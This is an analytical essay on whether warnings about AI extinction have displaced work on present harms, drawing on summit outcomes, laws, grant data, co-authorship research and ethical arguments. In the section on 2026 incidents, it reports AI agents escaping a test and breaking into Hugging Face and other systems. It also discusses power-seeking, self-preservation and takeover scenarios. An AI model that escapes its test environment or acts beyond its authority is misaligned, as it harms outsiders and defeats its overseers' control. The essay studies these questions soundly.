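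Present harms were still on the agenda that autumn, after half a year of open letters and alarming interviews about extinction. Buolamwini herself praised Biden's order on AI as quite comprehensive, and between June and November members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on matters such as privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. If extinction warnings had been pushing such harms off the agenda, the effect should have been easy to see by then. The bills are weaker evidence than the order because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills fail. The order also doesn't show what Biden would have signed without the warnings. He might have included stronger protections against discrimination, or he might not have issued an order about AI at all.

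### When safety left the programme

Later summits offer a rough test. If talk of extinction had been displacing bias and surveillance, those subjects should have received more attention when governments lost interest in extinction.

Governments lost interest quickly. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes how the meeting in Paris in February 2025 moved from safety to adoption and investment, and reports that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. Days later, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

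Present harms gained some attention at the Paris summit. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories promised to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. According to CSIS, the 61 countries and regional blocs that signed also agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and to pay more attention to its effect on the environment, though without substantial commitments. The summit was also far more open than the one at Bletchley Park. It had over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, while Britain had invited about 100 people to Bletchley.

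The Paris summit focused mostly on growth. President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. He described a European approach that protects intellectual property, creativity and children, but left out fundamental rights, which had been central to European policy since 2020. Critics of the Bletchley Park summit had wanted governments to discuss rights instead of remote catastrophes, but in Paris leaders played down both. The United States refused to sign the declaration, reportedly because it disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain refused because it thought the text lacked practical clarity and did not address harder questions of national security.

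The trade unions and rights groups had called the Bletchley Park summit a "missed opportunity" because it left out the communities and workers most affected by AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the same phrase about the Paris summit. CSIS reports similar disappointment with Paris among civil society organisations that had welcomed the British summit and now saw leaders promoting a race.

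India continued in this direction when it hosted the next summit in February 2026. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a turn from frontier risks towards economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. The preamble in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is about sharing AI's benefits with humanity. The United States and China endorsed the declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Two further commitments described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* were also voluntary.

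Switzerland will host the following summit in Geneva in June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, the Swiss government has promised that sponsors will not gain undue influence over the event, in response to a worry like the one about Bletchley Park's guest list.

The summits had different hosts with different interests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of talk about extinction. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the idea that this talk was the main obstacle to action on present harms. Once extinction was off the programme, social inclusion and jobs got more discussion but few binding measures, and investment got most of the attention.

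American policy changed even more abruptly when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack. A further order in the Federal Register (2025) required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's. The revocation removed the legal basis for both the protections against discrimination and the measures against dangerous models, which set back people who wanted rules against biased hiring software as well as those who feared losing control of AI.

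### Companies and rival states

In a more suspicious version of the distraction argument, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price attacked the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), partly for impugning the motives of scientists who raise the alarm. He also pointed out that good regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, though this leaves open how much attention each should get.

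In Paris, companies showed little sign of steering regulators towards dangers that lie years away, though they can benefit from doing so. Many had published plans for managing extreme risks, as they had promised at the 2024 summit in Seoul, but according to CSIS, none of them presented its plan in Paris. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show new products. Governments by then wanted to hear about growth, so companies had little need to frighten them.

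Competition between states explains more of the change. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports Vance's warning that too many rules could cripple a fast-growing industry. CSIS describes him as determined to preserve America's lead and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as equally keen to compete. She told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". In New Delhi, India joined an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter China's AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A government that fears falling behind in AI has a reason to avoid rules of every kind, including those that protect job applicants and those that guard against a machine takeover.

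### The laws of 2026

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, which are the source of many present harms. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU's powers to enforce rules for general-purpose models, which most concern people worried about extreme risks, still began in August 2026. At first glance, this timing strongly suggests that concern about extreme risks has displaced action on present harms.

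The same amending law, however, bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Deepfake abuse is as much a present harm as biased hiring, and the EU acted on it sooner. The rules for general-purpose models also concern more than extinction, since the same model may give instructions for making a pathogen, falsely report that someone was convicted of bribery, or screen job applications. The dates therefore don't show that the EU consistently delayed rules on present harms while moving faster on future ones.

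The likely causes of the postponement also have little to do with extinction. In February 2025, Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* reported that Europe already seemed to be having second thoughts about its strict rules, just as Vance was attacking them. Companies that would have to pay for compliance had an obvious reason to lobby for a delay, though that doesn't prove their lobbying caused it. Evidence of displacement would instead be something like a record of negotiators giving up the earlier deadline to keep the powers over general-purpose models, or of officials leaving one set of rules unfinished to work on the other.

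California's laws of September 2026 fit the displacement story even less well. One covers auditing AI, and another covers firing workers on the decision of AI alone. Being fired by an algorithm was the first example in the open letter of 2023, and three more years of warnings about extinction did not keep it off the state's agenda. Auditing could serve either camp, because the same legal power to inspect a system helps an auditor look for discrimination or for dangerous abilities. Nothing about the two laws suggests that California would have acted sooner or more firmly without the warnings, though it is possible.

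### Grants for work on present harms

Displacement of funding would mean that a donor cut or refused grants for work on present harms in order to pay for work on extreme risks. Donors could also do this less visibly by letting old grants expire.

The analyst who studied Google searches in 2023 also compiled data on grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major supporters of AI ethics organisations. The recipients were the Algorithmic Justice League, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, and AI for the People. The table shows the grants from 2021, before the surge of interest in extinction, and from 2023.

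| Donor and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years |
| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30m | none listed |
| MacArthur to the Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | $0.50m over 2 years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | none listed |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |
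| Total | $3.07m | $3.28m |

When Ford renewed its grants, its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $0.11 million a year to $0.44 million, and its support for DAIR from $0.33 million to $0.55 million. Both larger grants came in August 2023, after the open letter in March and the extinction statement in May. But the totals rose by only 7 per cent in two years, less than American prices did, although the 2023 list was drawn up before the year ended and may be missing some grants.

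These figures make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, and the analyst claimed no more than that. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the decisions made in August 2023 may reflect what they thought before the surge. The figures also don't cover the three years since. The three organisations are a small part of the field and were chosen for their prominence, but less famous groups would probably lose money first.

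On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, ten large American philanthropies announced that they intended to give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. They did not say over how many years. Given the timing, the pledge may have been a response to the attention extinction was getting, in which case the warnings would have brought money to the other side of the dispute, but this is a guess. A pledge without a timetable is also much weaker evidence than money that organisations have received.

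Accurate funding totals for the two fields can still mislead. Suppose donors give $50 million a year for work on extreme risks and $10 million for work on present harms, and then new donors worried about extinction add $50 million to the first field. The share for present harms falls from 17 to 9 per cent, although the amount stays the same. Extinction fears would have diverted money from present harms only if the new donors would otherwise have funded that work, or if existing donors had switched. People who give because they fear extinction may well have spent the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war instead.

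The totals also depend on what is counted as safety or ethics funding. A count of safety funding might include only charitable grants, or add the research that AI companies pay for and the budgets of government institutes. A count of ethics funding might include only organisations with "AI" in their name, or add civil liberties groups that work on police surveillance and university departments that study discrimination. Using a wide definition for one field and a narrow one for the other can produce almost any ratio. A better way to detect displacement would be to follow individual donors who support both fields and see whether they cut funding for one when they increase it for the other.

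### Who writes papers with whom

The best-known figure on research comes from Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations take place within either AI safety or AI ethics. They selected 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then built a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together.

They sorted the papers by keywords, 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and any other as mixed. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. They classified authors the same way, by combining their papers' scores.

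Some keywords divide the papers oddly. "Explainability" is a safety term, so a paper about explaining a refused loan to the applicant could count as safety research. "Meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons demand, is an ethics term. The safety list also includes general words such as "testing" and "validation", which could easily make a paper on racial bias count as mixed. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent respectively.

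A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then removed papers that weren't about either field, and two human annotators agreed with more than 90 per cent of a sample of its decisions. This largely solves the problem of irrelevant papers, but it doesn't correct the labels of the remaining papers, which still came from the keywords.

Roytburg and Miller left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people. Of these, 27 per cent were pure safety authors, 22 per cent were pure ethics authors, and 51 per cent were mixed. The more serious puzzle is why 83 per cent of collaborations stay within one field if half the researchers work in both.

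The paper's other percentages almost certainly contain the explanation. Of the collaborations that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent are with another safety author, and the figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. If 47 of every 100 collaborations join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each, then 83 of the 100 are within a field, as are 47 of the 64 that involve a safety author (73 per cent) and 36 of the 53 that involve an ethics author (68 per cent). These results match the published figures, and none of the 100 collaborations includes a mixed author. The same calculation works for the network of papers, where the published figures are 46.5 per cent for safety, 61.6 for ethics and 71.2 overall.

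Roytburg and Miller apparently either dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned them to the nearer field. They describe the 83.1 per cent as ties between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which suggests they dropped the mixed authors. In that case, the figure covers collaborations among 2,236 people, fewer than half of the network, and leaves out the people most likely to work across the divide.

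Excluding mixed authors, who have published in both fields, could change the result a lot. If there were another 100 collaborations involving at least one mixed author for every 100 counted, only 83 of the 200, or about 42 per cent, would be between two people who worked purely in the same field. The claim in the paper's abstract that over 80 per cent of collaborations occur within either field would then be wrong. If Roytburg and Miller instead assigned each mixed author to one field, the percentage covers everyone, but many of the collaborations they counted as within a single field involve people who have published in both.

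The 51 per cent figure probably overstates how much the fields mix, too. An author counts as mixed after one paper with keywords from both lists, even if their other nineteen papers are all about reward hacking. Roughly one paper in ten is mixed, so if mixed papers were spread at random, someone with five papers would have about a 40 per cent chance of having at least one. Some of those papers would count as mixed only because of a word like "testing". The true amount of separation is therefore somewhere between what the two headline numbers suggest. A clearer measure would count an author as mixed only after several papers with substantial work in each field.

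Other results in the paper do point to some separation. In the network, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are randomly shuffled. But the share is even lower for pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0 per cent, while for pairs of safety authors it is 23.6 per cent. Part of the distance between the fields therefore apparently comes from ethics research being spread among many small groups.

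Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore comes from how these researchers publish in general, with a few very prolific people widely connected, rather than from a quarrel between safety and ethics.

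Even if the two fields were completely separate, that would not show that one took resources from the other. Heart surgeons and dentists seldom write papers together, but that isn't evidence that dentistry takes resources from cardiology. Researchers may stay apart because they have different training, attend different conferences or study different things. Roytburg and Miller attribute the separation partly to disagreements over moral priority, including the distraction argument, but a co-authorship network can't show why two people never worked together.

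"Safety" in this study covers more than the risk of extinction. Existential risk appears in one of eight groups of safety keywords, and the others include jailbreaking, robustness and interpretability. The language model's instructions give an example of a safety paper about making a model less likely to produce harmful content, which addresses a present harm. The number of such papers could grow because chatbots are commercially successful, without any influence from Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

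If safety research were displacing ethics research, the shift would show up over time. Roytburg and Miller's records cover six years, so someone could use them to count how many authors began with papers on fairness and later wrote only about loss of control, and how many moved the other way. Records of jobs and doctoral places would also help, since a university that advertises a post in AI safety may have first considered one in AI ethics. Safety and ethics had nearly equal numbers of papers over the whole period, so safety had not crowded ethics out of these conferences by 2025, though ethics research might have grown faster if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

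## The arguments about which harms to put first

There is little evidence that talk of extinction has diverted public concern, legislation or money from present harms. But a donor with $10 million to give away, or a legislator with time for one bill, still has to choose which harms to put first. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, which Huw Price later expanded into a paper of his own. The two sides have since argued about much more than how likely extinction is.

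### Certainty

Most people who put present harms first do so because those harms have already happened. Alex Hanna, the research director of DAIR, and Emily Bender make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages. They also attack the evidence that AI could cause extinction, much of which comes from company laboratories that outsiders can't check. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems not in its training data, but refused to describe the data. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar complaint after Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, contrasting a "science fiction future" with risks that are "real and here now".

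*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, adds that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. People were still living through a pandemic, the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. The essay questions whether extinction from AI was as urgent as these.

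Price answers with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He shortens this to "big bang, low bar". His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, argued for hours that the seals could fail in freezing weather. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. No shuttle had exploded that way before, so a rule of acting only on kinds of disaster that have already happened would have allowed the launch.

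The comparison is loose, as Price partly admits. The engineers had designed the system they expected to fail, but nobody has yet built the machines that people fear will end humanity. He replies that experts often have to estimate risks without good statistics, and that a mistake about AI could kill eight billion people instead of seven. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction, as a criminal trial puts it on the prosecution. *Nature* had dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives" without assembling experts to match the ones who gave them.

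This is a good answer to the demand that people stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction should come first. People still have to deal with present harms while they watch for future ones, and the present harms may need most of the available effort.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful defence of acting on harms that have already occurred. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society gradually, over decades, as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that precaution is sometimes right, but want a stronger justification for it because it restricts people before anyone knows whether the harm will occur. They give examples of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American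 bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The government also restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that anyone can separate out a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples lend this some support. In a guide to their essay, published on their website *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by "AI psychosis", delusions linked to chatbots that flatter their users. They conclude that nobody can predict a technology's effects on society from the technology alone. If they are right, some of the worst harms of the next decade are also missing from today's records, and a government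 that waits for records will act only after people have suffered.

Even if accepted, the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" applies only to drastic measures against extreme risks. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that it doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, job losses or environmental damage.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

When *Nature* published its editorial, people who feared loss of control could point to toy examples and arguments. They can now point to the break-in at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions two more incidents that came to light later, one involving the software distribution service RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute worries that companies may not have to report similar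 incidents. That affects the argument from certainty, because victims, lawyers and journalists can record a wrongful arrest, while an AI company may be the only one that knows an agent has left its test.

The break-in showed that AI agents can escape a test and harm outsiders without anyone telling them to. It was also a present harm, so people who put present harms first should now want governments to deal with escaping agents too. But it doesn't show that such agents could take control from humanity, that they would try to, or that people couldn't recover. OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they had done.

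A hypothetical example shows how much one such incident should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She thinks a break-in like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AI is on course to cause extinction, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't, since capable software that nobody watches closely will sometimes cause accidents anyway. The break-in then triples the odds, and her estimate rises to three in a million. With the same assumptions, someone who started at 0.1 per cent ends at about 0.3 per cent. Both should be more worried than before, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about a thousand.

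The warnings from Anthropic's staff in September are harder to weigh. An employee who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent may have seen systems and test results that outsiders haven't. But sceptics can't check an estimate given without its reasoning, and Hanna and Bender made the same complaint about company research. People who expect AI to be extraordinarily powerful are also more likely to take jobs at AI companies, so the staff's worry is partly a result of who applies.

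### Scale

Extinction would kill everyone, so even a small reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal. Suppose a research programme cuts the risk of extinction from AI by one hundredth. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the programme reduces it to 0.099 per cent and saves an average of 8 billion × 0.001 × 0.01 = 80,000 lives. If the risk is one in a million, the same programme saves an average of 80 lives.

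Suppose a health service could use the same money to correct software that misjudges how ill some patients are, and that doing so would certainly save 500 lives. The better choice depends on the risk of extinction.

| Risk of extinction from AI | Expected lives saved by cutting it by one hundredth | Compared with 500 certain lives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 4,000,000 | 8,000 times as many |
| 0.1 per cent | 80,000 | 160 times as many |
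| 1 in 160,000 | 500 | The same |
| 1 in a million | 80 | Fewer than a sixth as many |

Two people can agree that every life counts equally, that there are eight billion people and that both programmes would work as advertised, but make opposite choices because they disagree about the probability of extinction. Analysts could dispute the health service's figure too, but probably only by a factor of two or three, while estimates of extinction risk can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. According to Price, NASA's managers and engineers differed by about that much over the shuttle's risk of catastrophic failure. The managers aimed for one in 100,000, while the engineers put it at about one in 100.

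The assumption that the programme would cut the risk by one hundredth is just as important and just as doubtful. If the risk were 0.1 per cent and the programme cut it by only one ten-thousandth, it would save 800 lives. An organisation could work for years without finding out which figure was right, because nobody can observe a risk of extinction falling from 0.1 to 0.099 per cent.

Someone unsure which estimate to believe can average them, weighting each by how likely it seems, and the higher one will then account for most of the result. A person who is 99 per cent confident in the one-in-a-million figure, and gives the 0.1 per cent figure a 1 per cent chance, should still expect the research programme to save about 880 lives. This puts numbers on Price's burden of proof, since a sceptic has to be more than 99 per cent sure before saving 500 lives for certain is the better choice.

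The same reasoning can be exploited, because anyone who describes a large enough disaster could claim all the money, however flimsy the story. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed thief who promises a reward so vast that handing over a wallet seems rational. Price accepts the problem but says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That answer works only for people who trust those estimates. It gives a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million no reason to adopt them.

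Price also proposes a standard for acceptable risk, based on air travel. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if they have about three serious accidents a year, the rate is about one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the human species. By this standard, even a risk of one in a million is ten times too high. But the airline rate is measured per flight, and AI has no equally clear unit. The limit could apply to each new model, each year or the whole future of the technology, and these would require very different levels of caution.

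### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only deaths, so it gives no weight to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit or Angela Lipps's months in jail. A fairer version would include other losses. If unfair hiring software harmed each of two million applicants as much as losing one week of healthy life, the total would be about 38,000 years, as much as 960 people would lose by dying 40 years early. That is more than the 500 lives in the example, even though the software killed no one. The calculation also omits outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future, which most definitions of existential risk include.

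It also treats lives as interchangeable. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the 80,000 expected lives are a reduction of one in 100,000 in each person's chance of dying. A patient sent home with a heart attack because of faulty software has far more at stake. Some philosophers would not simply add up the totals, because they think one person's very strong claim can outweigh very weak claims from a great many others.

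Counting future generations favours the programme instead. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion people from ever living, and their lives count as much as anyone's, the programme saves another 1,000 expected lives even at a risk of one in a million, enough to make it a better choice than the health service. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject this step because they don't think adding happy people makes the world better. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is one in a million and still choose differently, because only one of them counts people who may never be born.

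### Why experts' probabilities differ

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a large survey of researchers that Field cites, about 40 per cent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent.

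Moderate disagreements can add up to enormous ones if an argument has several steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the case for catastrophe into six claims, which Thorstad sets out. By 2070:

- it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents;
- people will have strong incentives to build them;
- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use;
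- some misaligned agents will seek power over people;
- the problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power;
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, so the overall probability is the product of all six. Someone who gives every claim 90 per cent gets 53 per cent, while someone who gives each 10 per cent gets one in a million. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that agents would seek power on the necessary scale, and doubt about that claim lowers the result however plausible the others are. But people are usually reluctant to give a claim 99 per cent, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely. The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen in other ways.

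*Why They Disagree* suggests that values play a fairly small part in this dispute. The study used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk that guests had reached on Lex Fridman's podcast. In the 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, the researchers looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40 per cent of these, forecasts 26 per cent, current facts 19 per cent and values only 11 per cent. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

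If that is right, research and experience could bring the two sides closer, which they couldn't do if the clash were over moral principles. But the guests were discussing how dangerous AI is, and values probably matter more when people choose which danger to deal with first. One podcaster had also invited all of them. On jobs, the same study found that forecasts made up an even larger share of root disagreements, at 48 per cent. Hanna and Bender describe layoffs that have already happened, but anyone who puts mass unemployment ahead of extinction because it is less speculative is comparing one forecast with another.

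Field's survey of 111 AI experts found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could switch off a system that misbehaved. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Of all the experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent thought people generally overstated them. These positions are compatible, because a risk can be overstated and still be serious enough to warrant concern.

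The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Field infers that explaining those ideas better would help, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of worry, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. In one table, 63 per cent of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The paper's abstract says that just 21 per cent had heard of it, which contradicts the table.

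The sample is also small and uneven. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably seven of them. They rejected the idea that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI much more firmly than academics did (1.3 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), but a group this small, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

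### Neglect

Effective altruists often argue that money does the most good where few others are spending it. Once the first person to inspect a city's bridges has found the worst cracks, the fiftieth may find nothing. If thousands of people work on privacy and discrimination and only a few hundred on loss of control, one more researcher may accomplish more in the smaller field.

This argument holds only if the danger is real and the work is useful, because a lack of existing work doesn't by itself justify funding. It also depends heavily on how people define the categories. Many researchers may work on present harms as a whole while hardly any work on some particular harms. Hanna and Bender mention hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English. Kapoor and Narayanan point to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that can't defend themselves against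 cyberattacks. A donor looking for neglected problems could easily start with these.

The case for working on a neglected problem also weakens as more people work on it. Extinction from AI was an obscure subject when Bostrom and Yudkowsky began writing about it, but it has since been discussed at summits and on front pages. Someone who chose it in 2010 because it was neglected should check whether that is still a good reason.

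### Tractability

People know how to reduce many present harms. Detroit changed how its police use face recognition after the Williams case, and anyone can count the arrests that follow. Alignment researchers have tried for more than a decade to make an agent accept shutdown, but they have no fully satisfactory solution and can't test their methods on systems that don't exist. A cautious donor may reasonably prefer a modest but measurable improvement.

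Some critics go further and say that dealing with ordinary failures would also address the risk of extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or gullible, so governments should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeover to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible disaster counts as human frailty because someone made a bad decision, the argument becomes too broad to help a government decide where to begin.

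They also examine the view that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof computer was simply not to build one. Blake Richards and his colleagues pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until machines ran the whole economy. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because people might misuse it.)

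Swoboda and colleagues think chances to intervene after someone has built a superintelligence are of little use, because it could copy itself, manipulate people and hack into whatever it needed. Much of this follows from their definition of a superintelligence as better than humans at almost everything, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such a machine is possible. Their argument against relying on earlier chances is stronger. Developers have to recognise a dangerous system in time to refuse to build it, and their competitors have to refuse as well. In 2023 no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause. OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents also suggests a discouraging answer to Schmidt's question.

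Comparing "present harms" with "extinction" hides large differences within each. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could guard against biological weapons by screening orders more carefully, which would help whether or not the customer had used AI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical reply to them, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Both sides can therefore point to practical work on at least one danger of enormous scale, while nobody has an easy remedy for the present harm of chatbots that confidently make things up.

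### Justice

Hanna and Bender's case depends on who is harmed as well as how many. They write that automated decisions take power from the poor and intensify the policing of Black and Indigenous families, and that companies pay gig workers badly to label traumatic material so that chatbots seem safe. The people who profit from these systems seldom suffer from their faults. On this view, a wrongly arrested man has a claim against the police and the software company, and they can't answer it by saying that their money would save more lives elsewhere.

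Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the argument in a 2024 article, "The TESCREAL Bundle". TESCREAL is an acronym for a group of related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time). Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that pursuing this ambition has produced systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

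The history of these movements can't show that the danger is imaginary, so Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is more useful. Engineers can test a system built for a specific task, such as reading X-rays, but nobody can specify a complete set of safety tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on well-defined systems. People who fear extinction could accept much of that. Yudkowsky, for example, also wants companies to stop trying to build machines that are supposed to do everything, though for a very different reason.

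Defenders of work on preventing extinction reply that extinction would kill everyone, including the people whom present AI systems already mistreat. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. Suppose a city faces a small risk of a flood that would drown everybody, while a leaking factory is poisoning one poor district. The district's residents have reason to want a flood wall, but they can fairly object if the council spends its whole budget on it. They can demand that somebody stop the leak and that they have a say in how the council divides the money.

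There is also a justice argument for worrying about extinction. If the heads of a few companies believe their work might kill everyone, they are imposing that risk on eight billion people, nearly all of whom have no say in it and will get little of the profit. Hanna and Bender make the same complaint about biased software, though extinction would harm more people and is less certain.

### Who gains from talk of powerful AI

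The *Nature* editorial called talk of doomsday a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, it also said that such talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists also complained that this group dominates the discussion.

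Bender and Hanna think warnings of doom are a form of advertising. As Horgan summarises their argument in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, the warnings imply that a machine capable of killing everyone must have extraordinary powers, and that the public should therefore trust its makers to save humanity from it. Horgan himself compares AI moguls to gangsters running a protection racket. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that company warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

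Swoboda and colleagues answer that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy firms did. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They also cite a complaint by whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about risks, which a company trying to frighten people would have little reason to do. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter calling for a pause, so critics could question his interests too.

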